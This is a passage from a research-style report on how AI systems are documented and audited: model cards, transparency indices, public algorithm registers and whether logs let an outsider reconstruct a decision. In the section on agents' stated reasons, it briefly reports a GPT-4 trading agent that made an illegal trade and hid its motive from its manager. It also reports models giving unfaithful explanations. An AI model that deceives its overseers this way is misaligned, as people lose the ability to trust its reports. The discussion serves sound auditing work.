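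Organisations can also make follow-up compulsory. Two of the people Worth and colleagues interviewed had built their own versions of the Canvas with mandatory later stages, and another had used the Canvas to persuade senior colleagues to introduce compulsory ethics activities across a team. Such rules make the process less dependent on one enthusiast, although someone still needs the authority to enforce them.

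Practitioners complain that nobody rewards paperwork, but none of these studies tested rewarding it. A firm could give people time for documentation and count it towards promotion. It would have to choose the measure carefully, since the employees who altered their data before an audit were also responding to a target. Counting completed forms would encourage people to fill them with anything. It might be better to check whether a colleague from another team can work out from a few records what the writers decided and why.

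## Experiments on whether documentation changes what people do

Researchers can learn from interviews why people leave fields blank, but interviews are a poor way to find out whether documentation changes decisions, because a team that documents its work carefully may also be careful in other ways. An experiment can separate the effect of documentation from the effect of that general care by giving a document to some people and not to others, or by giving people different documents for similar tasks.

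### Noticing an ethical problem

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested datasheets for datasets on 23 people who worked with machine learning, eight of them students. All of them received a brief from a fictional jewellery chain that wanted to detect faces on its security cameras, and later to recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. They also received a sample of the training data, 171 photographs that Boyd had selected so that about 71% appeared to show men and 89% white people. Eleven randomly chosen participants also got a datasheet, which acknowledged that the data were mostly white and male and that the people in the photographs had not necessarily agreed to their use.

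Participants spent about 25 minutes planning what to do while thinking aloud. Seven of the 11 with a datasheet raised an ethical issue without prompting, compared with four of the 12 without one. This result is encouraging but far from conclusive. If the datasheet had no effect, random assignment would still produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 15% of the time. Boyd also decided which remarks counted from recordings that showed who had a datasheet.

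Boyd then interviewed the participants, with questions that came gradually closer to ethics. Everyone without a datasheet eventually named an ethical issue, five of them only after a direct question. They already knew enough to see a problem, so the datasheet may have helped by making ethics seem part of the job. Asking people about ethics might achieve much of the same effect with less effort, though Boyd warns that people asked at every meeting could start answering "no" out of habit.

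An honest negative answer in a datasheet can evidently be useful to a reader. One participant dismissed much of the datasheet as irrelevant until they reached the question of whether anyone had analysed the effect on the people in the photographs. The answer was no, and the participant said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable".

Participants who noticed a problem did not always propose a remedy, and too few did so during the 25 minutes for Boyd to compare the two groups. In the interviews, they disagreed about what balanced data would look like. Four wanted the photographs to match the shops' location or customers, four wanted equal numbers from each group, and one wanted them to match the criminal population. Teams that notice the same problem could therefore build quite different systems. Many participants worried about privacy, but only two considered ways to protect it. All four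 people who suggested replacing the dataset had a datasheet, which may mean that knowing where data came from makes it easier to reject.

### Arguing for or against a system

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared a short card that uses charts with a longer written report that has much the same content. Each of the 235 participants, all in the United States, read a card about one supermarket system and a report about another. One system recognised customers' faces at the checkout, and the other read number plates in the car park. After each document, participants wrote an email supporting or opposing the system. Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

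| Participants | Email score with report | Email score with card | Average time with report | Average time with card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 AI developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| 65 compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| 105 members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

People wrote better emails in less time with the card, which suggests that a file can contain the right facts and still be too long to help its readers. But a high score required a clear recommendation and varied arguments about risks, data, benefits and mitigations. The card set these out side by side, so a writer could score well by repeating them. The scores don't show whether the recommendations were right. Everyone had one of two kinds of document, so the study also can't show what people would have written with none.

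Bogucka and colleagues would still use reports rather than cards where someone needs detailed evidence of compliance. They cite a study by Bracamonte and colleagues in which non-experts understood a short model card better than a long one but trusted the AI slightly less. A short explanation may therefore serve a rejected applicant best, with the full file available to her lawyer or a regulator.

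*RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a better description of risks affects which model people choose. The software finds the cards of similar models and descriptions of real incidents, and a language model uses them to draft a list of risks, the uses they affect and possible remedies. In a first study, 50 developers each wrote to a manager twice asking to use a model in recruitment, once using a RiskRAG report and once using the risk sections of an ordinary model card. The RiskRAG report was preferred by 74% of them. The developers rated it higher for offering clear ways to reduce risks (4.08 against 3.08 out of five), but not significantly higher for being easy to understand or relevant to the task.

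The second study came closer to a real decision. In it, 115 developers, designers and media professionals chose between two models for a task such as subtitling broadcasts. They then read about an incident involving that kind of system, along with either a RiskRAG report or the risk sections of an ordinary card, and could change their choice. Everyone did this once with each kind of document. Among the 38 developers, 82% changed their minds with RiskRAG and 76% with the ordinary card, a difference of about two people. Among the 40 designers, 70% did so with RiskRAG and 62% with the ordinary card, a difference of about three people. Media professionals were no more likely to change their minds with RiskRAG.

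Most developers and designers changed their minds whichever document they read. The incident description that accompanied both documents and the invitation to reconsider may explain much of this. But developers and designers explained their choices better and identified more risks with RiskRAG. Developers and media professionals became less confident after reading either document. Rao and colleagues interpret a larger fall in confidence with RiskRAG as a sign of caution, but the difference between the two documents was not statistically significant.

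The researchers deliberately paired models with comparable strengths and risks, so neither was the right answer. This suits a study of how people deliberate, but the results can't show whether a risk report leads people to choose a safer model.

### Adding cards to published models

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) studied model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. On 1 October 2022 the site held 74,970 models, of which 32,111 (about 43%) had a card. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. That doesn't prove that cards attract users, because developers may be more likely to write cards for models that are already popular.

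The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained. They found a section on training in 74.3% of cards, but one on limitations in only 17.4% and one on evaluation in 15.4%. Even among the cards for the 100 most downloaded models, only 39% covered limitations. Such omissions were still common in July 2024, when Rao and colleagues found that 14% of 450,000 cards mentioned risks.

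To test whether a card affects use, one of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had no card or a card of 100 words or fewer. Each new card took about 40 minutes to write and averaged nearly 600 words. The team compared the models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with those of 92 similar models that got no new card.

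For the first batch of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, about the same as the 2.4% rise in the comparison group. For the second batch of 16, which went online a week later, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group showed no significant change. Liang and colleagues suggest that the US Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. But the holiday fell on 24 November 2022, within three weeks of both uploads, so it does not easily explain why only the second batch showed an effect.

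Downloads are also an ambiguous measure of whether a card is beneficial. If a card showed that a language model misreads CVs by people writing in a second language, the provider of the ranking tool might choose another model, which would reduce downloads but benefit applicants. A rise in downloads could include people who download a model for a purpose that its card warns against.

### What language models can draft

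Tens of thousands of models on the site had no card, so even forty minutes per model would add up to a lot of work. Software was already filling in some facts. Of the 639 cards with a section on environmental impact, 542 contained standard text from software that builds models and writes part of the card. Language models can draft much more than this, including sections that call for judgment.

Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, ran two tests using 48 Hugging Face models with long, original cards. In one, a language model rearranged each card to fit a standard template. It kept a median of 93.8% of the items of information, but left out some of the developers' reasons for what they did, such as the aim of an evaluation. About 10% of subsections contained invented or misread content. In eight of the 48 cards, these errors concerned the developers'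 motivation for choosing their training data, even though the model had been told to write "Not available" where the original gave no information.

In the other task, a newer language model wrote a card for each model using its published files and, for 26 of the models, a research paper as well. It had to cite a source for every statement and write "Insufficient information" if it found none. A jury of language models detected no factual errors in 26 of the 48 drafts, and between one and three faulty subsections in each of the others. Most errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as a wrong dataset size. About 23% were unsupported inferences, such as inferring from a model's name that it specialised in a language. The researchers did not check the jury's verdicts, and the jury was given only the files that each draft cited, so it could have missed conflicts with other files.

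Toma and colleagues then removed the research papers and had the language model write the cards again. For all 26 models that had a paper, the field for why the developers chose their training data now read "Insufficient information". The remaining files were mostly technical, and the language model could not recover the developers' reasons from them. "Insufficient information" is the right entry, because a reader can see that the reason is missing and ask for it.

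This loss barely showed in an overall similarity score. The drafts without papers still scored a median of 0.91 against the earlier ones, where 1 means practically identical in meaning. A firm that judged a drafting tool by such a score could miss that the reasons had disappeared.

RiskRAG can suggest risks that a model's developers never wrote down, because similar models tend to share them. When it drew on ten similar cards, it recovered about 75% of the risks listed in a set of popular cards. It also listed creating misleading images as a risk of a model that cannot generate images. These suggestions can help a team that has yet to decide, since someone can reject the irrelevant ones. But if a provider pasted them into its file after release, a reader might wrongly conclude that the team had weighed those risks beforehand.

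### An experiment that would come closer to harm

Boyd measured what people noticed, Bogucka and Rao measured what people wrote and preferred, and Liang measured what people downloaded. None of these studies tracked a system in use to see whether it wronged fewer people, so someone could do well on all these measures and still release a tool that wrongly rejects applicants.

A more direct test would randomly assign whole teams, because colleagues share records and talk to each other. Each team would spend perhaps eight weeks building a hiring tool from the same data and choosing an interview threshold. The data would contain faults that a careful team could find, such as managers' ratings that favour men. Some teams would use a decision-record template that asks for reasons, rejected alternatives and who approved each choice. Others would keep their usual notes but get the same discussion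 time, so that extra time to think could not explain a difference. For a third group, software could draft the records afterwards, which would show how much any effect depends on people writing the records themselves.

Assessors would run every finished tool on the same test applicants and compare errors and selection rates. They could not see the teams' files, because these would reveal who had used the template. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners worry documentation may become a compliance exercise, so counting completed forms would be a poor substitute for testing the tools. A separate panel could read the files and try to explain or challenge each threshold, because a record might help with redress even if it did not improve the tool.

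Such an experiment would be expensive. Suppose a planted fault survives in 60% of the tools built by ordinary teams and 40% of those built by teams using the template. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 97 teams in each group. If the template cut survival to 30%, they would need about 42 per group. Student teams would cost less, but they might not face the deadlines and managers that lead people in firms to skip the template.

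Even then, the researchers would be counting faults in test tools, not harm to real applicants. A large employer could get closer to measuring that harm by introducing the template to some product teams, chosen at random, a year before the others, and having outside auditors check samples of live decisions from both groups. It should not rely on incidents reported by its own teams, because a template that helped staff notice mistakes would probably increase reports at first and could look harmful even though it was working.

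## What studies of published documentation show

Experiments on documentation are expensive, but anyone can read what organisations publish, and several research teams have counted what model cards, company disclosures and government registers contain. These counts show how much an outsider can learn about an AI system without the developer's help. They are weaker evidence of whether the system is safe or what the developer keeps in its own files.

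### Three measurements of safety information

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. All but two (99.6%) had a model card. Liang and colleagues found cards for about 43% of models in 2022, but they counted every model on the site, so the two figures don't show how much practice has improved. Chae and colleagues then searched the cards for words linked to 12 kinds of risk taken from a NIST document on generative AI. On this basis, they classed 376 of the 500 models (75.2%) as having safety-specific content.

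In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) rated 100 Hugging Face cards for models of different types and sizes. They marked each of 11 topics as detailed, only mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, studied AI bills of materials. A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components, which helps a company find every product that contains a faulty part. For an AI model, the list includes datasets, licences and links to source code, among other things. The researchers used a tool from OWASP, a software security organisation, to generate 97,940 lists from the information on the pages of models with more than 100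 downloads. Technical limitations appeared in 16.74% of the lists and a safety-risk assessment in 9.76%.

| Study | Documents | What counted as safety information | Share that had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | Cards of the 500 most-downloaded models | A word from the keyword list | 75.2% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 cards of varied models | A safety evaluation, detailed or only mentioned | About 65% |
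| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 lists generated by software | An entry in the safety-risk field | 9.76% |

Much of the gap between 75.2% and 9.76% comes from the methods. Chae and colleagues used a broad keyword list, which includes "capabilities" under both information security and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and any word beginning with "environment" under environmental impact. A card that praises a model's coding capabilities and tells users to set up a Python environment would therefore match three risk categories without mentioning safety. The weapons category had matches for 256 of the 500 models, many of them probably from the word "capabilities".

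The OWASP tool seems to err in the other direction, missing information that some developers had written. It found evaluation metrics for none of the 97,940 models, although Mamirov and colleagues found them in more than 90 of 100 cards. It also found no statements of intended use or ethical considerations. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may affect which fields appear. Their sample also extends far below the 500 most popular models, so some of the difference could be real.

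Nearly every list had an entry in the description field, but only 211 of the 97,940 (0.22%) had more than placeholder text there. The fields that the file format requires were complete in every list.

### What a warning is worth to a provider

Chae and colleagues complain that safety sections often consist of general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content". These sections often omit how the developer tested the model, which failures it saw and under what conditions safety got worse.

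Suppose the provider of the CV-ranking tool wants to build it on a language model from Hugging Face, and the model's card warns of possible bias. The provider can't tell from the warning whether anyone tested the model on CVs or how large any bias is. The warning helps applicants only if it prompts the provider to run its own test.

The provider also can't assume that a popular model has a good card. Among the 500 models, downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of governance keywords in the documentation. The developer mattered much more. Cards from Meta and Google had many of these keywords, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models had few.

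Cards also seldom state in any standard way whether a developer trained a model on another model's outputs. If the ranking tool favoured certain phrasings, the provider might replace the tool's language model with another company's and still see the same preference, because both models had learned from the same source.

Documentation was better where developers had published other material. Erfan and colleagues found that 49.04% of the lists with both a research paper and a declared dataset included technical limitations, compared with 7.16% of those with neither. Writing a paper may make developers think about limitations, or careful developers may be more likely both to write papers and to document limitations.

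These figures describe models, most of which are not high-risk AI. About 84% of the lists in the bill-of-materials study were for models that generate text. Such a model becomes part of a high-risk system when someone uses it to build a hiring tool or a medical device. The provider must then write technical documentation for the whole system, but the AI Act does not require the provider to publish it. Poor model cards on Hugging Face make this documentation harder to write, but they are not evidence that providers of hiring tools document their systems poorly.

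### Results without reasons

None of the three teams measured how often developers explain the choices behind the finished product, though it is plausible that they seldom do. The teams' lists of keywords, topics and fields have no item for why a developer chose one design, which alternatives it rejected or who approved the release, so a card that explained all three would score no higher in their counts.

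The omission is informative because researchers tend to count what they and the people who design templates consider important. Mamirov and colleagues went on to build a scoring scheme for documentation, using Annex IV of the AI Act as one of its baselines. The scheme gives points for details such as the release date, energy use and resistance to attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, but none for the rationale behind decisions, which Annex IV requires.

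Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" to fix the faults they found, and it would be much better than a general warning. Developers would record which other models had influenced theirs, how their own model responded to several kinds of harmful request, what they had not tested and when they planned to review the card. But the template has no field for the reasons behind the training method, the options the team rejected or the person who approved the release.

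Toma and colleagues' drafting test suggested that developers may put their reasons in a research paper, but only 13.50% of the lists in the bill-of-materials study included a reference to one.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Foundation models are large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of these models on 100 indicators. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices. For six companies, the researchers gathered the public information themselves, with help from an AI agent whose findings they checked by hand. The companies could also discuss their results with the researchers.

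The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people used the models after release. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model, so readers can't tell how much a good result is due to test questions appearing in the training data.

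The average had been 58 in 2024, but the researchers changed the indicators and made several of them stricter, so the fall does not reflect companies' behaviour alone. Some companies did become less open. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used in training, but in 2025 it did not. According to the project's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures willingness to take part.

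The index comes closer to covering decisions than the studies of model cards do. Its indicators cover the purpose of each data-processing method, the stages of a model's release, the company's risk thresholds and how it organises the staff who build and deploy the model. Earlier editions also covered how a developer makes release decisions. But none of the 2025 indicators is specifically about rejected alternatives or who approved a release. A company could earn the point for risk thresholds by publishing the thresholds alone, which would leave an outsider in much the same position as the reviewer who found "threshold 0.70" in the supermarket chain's settings file.

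The ratings of xAI show how much a transparency score depends on what it measures. Mamirov and colleagues gave the company's documentation about 80% of their maximum score, while the company scored 14 out of 100 in the index. Critical risks and safety evaluation, on which xAI's documentation concentrates, account for 45% of the weight in their scheme. The index has 34 indicators on the resources that go into a model and 36 on its distribution and use. Mamirov and colleagues also used a different method, in which three language models rated whatever a web search found and the majority view was taken. A bank choosing a supplier could reach opposite conclusions about xAI depending on which score it saw, even if both teams had applied their own rules correctly.

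### System cards from leading laboratories

In a system card, a laboratory describes a whole AI system, including the safeguards around the model. System cards can be far more detailed than ordinary model cards, so they are the hardest test of the idea that published documents leave out choices.

*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the software company Red Hat, describes OpenAI's card for its 2025 model GPT-5. The card covers the system's capabilities and limits, safety tests before and after deployment, and evaluations by outside organisations. Mamirov and colleagues add that several external groups tried to provoke harmful behaviour, and that the card includes assessments of biological risk, cybersecurity, deception and the tendency to flatter users. A reader would learn far more about how the system behaved under test from this card than from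 a typical one on Hugging Face.

Neither account mentions a rejected design, a reason for the decision to release or the name of whoever approved it. But each account is only a few lines long, so these omissions are weak evidence that the card itself lacks this information.

Anthropic's cards may contain more than test results. Sidhpurwala and colleagues report that the cards include tests aligned with the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which bases the safeguards a model needs on how dangerous its capabilities are. If a laboratory compares a result with a limit it set beforehand, rather than reporting only the score, it gives part of its reason for releasing the model.

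The seven questions applied earlier to governance toolkits would be a fairer test of a system card than a keyword search. For each question, a reader would mark the sentence that answers it, or leave the question blank if no sentence does.

### Public registers of algorithms

Government registers are more relevant to high-risk AI, because some of the systems in them affect decisions about individual people. A public register of algorithms is a database in which organisations describe the systems they use. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) cites a count of 34 such registers in the EU. Only 18% of the countries in the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) require the disclosure of government AI systems.

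*Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) compares the British and Chinese registers by reviewing the official rules, templates and guidance and analysing the published entries. The British register follows the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which began as a voluntary scheme in 2021 and became compulsory for central government in February 2024. The register had fewer than ten entries in 2022, roughly 80 by 2025, and 125 in a later count published by the OECD.

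Public bodies use a single template for each tool in the register to describe its purpose, how it works and its effects. Published entries also include impact assessments and measures to reduce risk. One entry describes a tool that helps police officers grade the risk of further domestic abuse, where a wrong grade could leave someone in danger. Pi and colleagues note that outsiders have used the register to investigate government systems.

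Nobody reviews an entry before publication, and a department that fails to register a tool faces no penalty and can keep using it. Each department decides for itself when a change is large enough to require an update. A senior official is responsible for keeping each entry accurate, but may not be the person who approved the tool.

*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in Canada's first federal AI register, published in November 2025. The team counted the answers in the structured fields and coded the descriptions for what departments wrote about data, uncertainty, training and human judgment. One researcher did the initial coding and the team settled disagreements by discussion. They did not calculate how often coders agreed, so the simple counts are more reliable than the interpretations.

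The entries for 24.4% of the systems specified no data practices. Departments rarely described how staff learn to interpret a system's outputs or recognise its failures, and some entries mentioned no risks or limitations. The fields Das and colleagues list include a system's users, capabilities, data sources, results and developer, but none records the reasons behind a design or who approved it.

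Free text supplies some of what the fields omit. Many departments wrote that they wanted to reduce workload or manage backlogs, which explains why they wanted a system but not why they chose AI over more staff, or what errors they were prepared to accept. This hardly matters for many entries, since 86% of the systems are for internal use, and a tool that summarises documents for civil servants needs less justification than one that screens travellers.

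A sparse public entry may also be only a small part of what an organization has documented. Canadian departments must complete a separate impact assessment for automated systems used in decisions about individuals. In China, where companies must register public-facing AI services, they must give the regulator a security self-assessment tailored to the type of algorithm, along with proof of who is responsible for it. The 5,822 entries that were public in November 2025 contain little more than the names of the company and product, the type of algorithm and its purpose, so they omit almost everything the companies filed. Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can verify all of it, but the regulator can at least read it, and failure to register can keep a service off the market.

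An organisation's internal records may be no better than its public ones. The practitioners Heger and colleagues studied left questions blank in forms meant for colleagues at their own company. If a register entry gives no reason for a design, only someone with access to the internal records, such as a regulator or an auditor, can find out whether anyone wrote a reason down.

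## Whether logs let an outsider reconstruct a decision

An auditor who wants to know why the ranking tool placed an applicant forty-eighth would probably start with the supermarket chain's log. The applicant's entry might contain only a date, an applicant number, the score of 61 and the rank of 48.

To work out why she scored 61 rather than 75, the auditor would need to know which version of the model was running and what settings and instructions it had. If the tool looked up the job description before scoring her, he would need the text it retrieved, because someone may have rewritten the description since. He would also need a record of any human edits, such as a recruiter correcting a misread date in the CV and running the tool again. The AI Act sets no minimum contents for a hiring tool's log, so a lawful log could lack all of this information.

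Many logs hold enough data to repeat a decision but too little to judge it, as Solozobov (2026) points out in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*. For example, a fraud model scores a payment at 0.72, just under the 0.75 threshold for human review. The payment goes through and turns out to be fraudulent. An investigator can reproduce the score, but she also needs to know whether 0.75 was a sensible threshold for that type of payment.

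A log can also accurately record a mistake. If a customer's recent transactions arrive late, a payment that should have scored 0.85 might score 0.62. The log correctly records 0.62, and the entry looks like one for a harmless payment. Nobody reviewed the payment, so no other file shows the error. Fraud is usually discovered eventually, but the supermarket chain never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

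### Why a rerun may give another answer

Running the saved CV through the model again is a reasonable check on a conventional scoring model, but a language model may give a different answer each time. Mahale cites an experiment by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which sent the same prompt to a language model 1,000 times. The company set the model's temperature to zero, which removes deliberate randomness from its choice of words, and still got 80 different answers. All of them began with the same 102 tokens (words or parts of words).

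The differences arose because the server processed each request in a batch with others, and the batches varied with how busy the server was. With software that removed this effect, all 1,000 answers matched. A firm that runs its own model could install such software, but a firm that rents a model depends on the vendor to install it.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test in which a researcher ran AI systems on identical financial tasks more than 4,700 times. The most advanced models repeated their decisions 50% to 96% of the time. Some much smaller models repeated theirs almost every time but gave the right answer only 20% to 42% of the time, so a matching rerun is not evidence that the original decision was good.

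If an auditor reruns a ranking and an applicant's position changes, the auditor has to find out whether chance, a different input or a new model version caused the change. Vendors sometimes update the models they host without telling customers, so the auditor can rule out a new version only if the log records which version produced the original ranking.

### Decisions spread over many steps

An AI agent uses a model to choose and carry out a series of actions, such as searching a database or sending an email. Suppose the chain replaces its ranking tool with several agents. A coordinating agent divides up the work, another summarises the CVs, a third checks qualifications with an outside service and a fourth compares the candidates. The coordinating agent then writes a shortlist that leaves out the applicant.

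Solozobov uses the term "decision diffusion" for when an outcome like this emerges from a chain of delegated choices. The summarising agent may have left out her two years as a shift manager, in which case the comparing agent never considered them. Neither agent decided to reject her, and no single log records the whole decision.

Solozobov calls a related problem "evidence fragmentation". Each agent keeps its own log in its own format, often without a shared identifier for the decision. The instructions one agent gave another may have existed only in temporary memory, which the software clears when the task ends. The auditor could have four accurate logs and still be unable to tell which entries concern this applicant.

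Solozobov sets out six properties that a recorded decision event should have and rates four types of system on whether they produce each one without extra recording software. In the table, "hidden" means the information exists inside the system but nobody can extract it.

| Property of the record | Fixed rules | Rules plus a trained model | Trained model with human review | Team of AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
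| Context: the data available at the time | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Logic: the rules or model applied to the data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hidden |
| Boundary: what separates one outcome from another | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Quality: signs of how reliable the decision was | Yes | Partly | Partly | Hidden |
| Override: whether someone intervened, and on what basis | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
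| Timing: the order of events, protected against alteration | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Share rated "yes" | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

The zero for agents is a little harsh, because "partly" counts as zero. If it counted as half a point, the scores would be 0.92, 0.75, 0.58 and 0.17, in the same order. The rating also applies only to teams of agents that delegate freely. A single agent following fixed steps might do better.

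Solozobov derived these ratings by reasoning about how the systems work and did not examine any real logs. Some are debatable. For example, a trained model gets a "yes" for logic because an engineer can store and rerun it, even though nobody can tell from the model why an applicant scored 61.

The trained model with a human reviewer scores lower than the more automated mix of rules and model. A reviewer may step in for reasons that nobody writes down, whereas a rule leaves a record of what triggered it.

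Solozobov proposes that each agent record the task it received, the limits it checked, the work it passed on and the result, under an identifier that links all the agents' records. This would raise the ratings for quality and override to "partly", but logic would stay hidden and there would still be no record of the boundary. The scheme would work only if every agent took part. If the qualifications service uses another company's model, there may be no way to make that company produce such records. Solozobov has not built or tested the proposal.

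### Why an agent's stated reason is not a record

The coordinating agent could add a reason to its log, such as "insufficient retail experience". But the model generates that reason just as it generates the shortlist, and nothing in the process ensures that retail experience affected the result.

Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-4, a model from 2023, the role of a stock trader, put it under pressure and passed it inside information. It usually made the illegal trade, and it usually concealed its motive when it reported to its manager. The experiment was designed to induce misconduct, so it is weak evidence of how often agents mislead people in ordinary work. Another study they cite, more relevant to hiring and credit, found that when language models classified financial data and explained which inputs had mattered, their explanations did not match the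 inputs that had driven their answers.

The auditor can still test the stated reason. He could run the application many times with and without an extra year of retail experience and compare the average ranks, since a single pair of runs could differ by chance. If the extra experience makes no difference but removing the gap in the applicant's CV does, the stated reason is probably wrong.

Solozobov recommends backing up stated reasons with checks by ordinary software. For example, the chain's software could record that the job required two years of retail experience and that the application listed one year. This would be better evidence than the agent's stated reason, although something the software did not check might also have influenced the agent.

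### Tests of what records contain

In *Brain API*, Chernov (2026) built a prototype that chooses between possible ways to carry out a request and records its choice. Chernov compared this record with the log of an admission controller, a program that accepts or refuses a single proposed change to a computer system. The comparison covered ten decisions, each between an option that complied with a policy and one that did not. Chernov then checked whether each record alone contained the answers to six questions an auditor might have.

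| Auditor's question | Prototype's decision record | Admission log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system allow the request? | Yes | Yes |
| Which option did it use? | Yes | No |
| What else did it consider? | Yes | No |
| Why did it reject each rejected option? | Yes | Yes |
| Was a compliant alternative available? | Yes | No |
| Can someone re-derive the decision and check it? | Yes | No |

The decision record contained the answers to an average of 6.0 questions, a perfect score, and the admission log to 2.0. The perfect score is unsurprising because Chernov both designed the record and wrote the questions. The admission log could not contain the answers to questions about alternatives, because an admission controller processes only one proposal at a time. The test still shows why an auditor can't recover rejected options from an ordinary log of what a system accepted or refused, however carefully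 the firm stores it.

Chernov re-derived each decision by taking the highest-ranked option that had passed the policy check, and got the original choice in all ten cases. This confirms that the choices followed from the recorded rankings, but the rankings could have been wrong.

The prototype's records also lacked parts of Chernov's own definition of a full decision record: the circumstances at the time, the details of the request and the steps of the chosen plan. They were still enough to answer all six questions. None of the six is about who was responsible or how to challenge the result, though both are among Brandes's ten questions for a decision record.

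Ren and colleagues set a harder test in their November 2026 survey of research on AI trading agents. A reviewer should be able to reconstruct a single decision from records alone, which requires time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, a link between each order and the intention behind it, the model version and configuration, and any human intervention. They found no study that recorded all five. The closest recorded three, and the omissions varied. Two studies kept inputs, reasoning and links to orders but not human approvals, while another kept approvals but not reasoning.

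The survey covered research projects, many of them designed to test whether agents could make money. Trading firms may keep better records, so the survey is stronger evidence of what researchers neglect than of what a regulator would find at a bank. One person did the coding, often from summaries rather than full papers, and the researchers call the results provisional.

A hypothetical example in the survey shows why records should also cover an agent's memory. On day 1, an agent reads an altered headline saying that Nvidia has been upgraded, and stores the belief that the company's outlook is positive. It orders 2,000 shares on day 3 and 1,000 on day 5, and a loss on day 9 leads to a review. A log of the orders would be accurate, but the reviewer could trace them to the false headline only if the firm had also recorded when the agent stored the belief and which orders relied on it.

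### Finding the step that caused the outcome

Even with a full record of the steps, it can be hard to tell which one mattered. Ren and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of the runs, but the decisive step in only 14.2%.

Mahale's four-step example showed why an investigator may need a record of random draws. Mahale develops that argument into a specification with twelve requirements and three levels that go beyond what the AI Act requires. At the lowest level, someone can recover every step in order, with its inputs and outputs. Mahale thinks most existing monitoring tools already allow this.

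At the next level, an investigator can change one step and rerun the rest under the original conditions. To allow this, the record must include the source of each random draw, the software and hardware in use, and any outside information as it stood when the agent read it. It must also identify actions that are unsafe to repeat, such as sending the applicant a rejection email.

At the top level, Mahale would also require logs to be kept as long as the technical documentation, which means ten years rather than six months. The companies involved would need a common identifier for each decision, and the documentation would have to state who holds which part of the record.

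The costs vary widely. Making random draws reproducible costs nothing if engineers build it in when they design the system, but nobody can add it afterwards. Storing the probabilities the model used to generate each word is the most expensive requirement. Without them, a firm could still attribute causes, but with wider margins of error.

Mahale has shown what these methods would need, but not that they work on real systems. The main planned experiment would have tested whether the records that firms keep can be used to identify the steps that caused an outcome. Mahale could not run it without access to a live system of the right kind, and no provider has yet tried to meet the specification. The method also measures a step's influence by letting the agent choose again, so if the agent always makes the same choice, the measured influence is zero even when that choice determined the outcome.

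### What recent guidance asks for

Guidance on managing AI agents that followed an international meeting in Singapore in May 2026 is more specific about logs than the AI Act is. It advises developers to record inputs, each use of a tool and its settings, outputs and outcomes. They should also record how the agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. Under the guidance, users should be able to inspect what an agent did for them.

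Deployers should adapt the logging to their own use, protect the logs against tampering and set up alerts. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating system is responsible for keeping the audit trail coherent, including across companies. In the shortlist example, the responsible party would probably be the supermarket chain or its software supplier, so the auditor would at least know whom to ask.

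If the chain followed this advice, the auditor would have far more evidence than a score and a rank. But the record of rejected plans would come partly from the agent's own account of its reasoning, which the auditor would need to test like any other stated reason. Protecting a log against tampering also does not ensure that the log is complete.

### Why an unaltered log can be incomplete

Integrity means that nobody has altered a record since it was written, and completeness means that nothing is missing. A hash chain is a common way to protect integrity. A hash is a short code calculated from a record, and it changes if the record does. Each entry in the chain contains the hash of the previous one, so if someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry.

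*No Decision Without a Record* (2026) points out that a hash chain still passes inspection after losing its newest entries, because the remaining links are intact. An action that nobody logged also leaves no gap, since the next entry links to the last one written. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident logs, protects the events that reach the recorder but explicitly does not aim to guarantee that every event reaches it.

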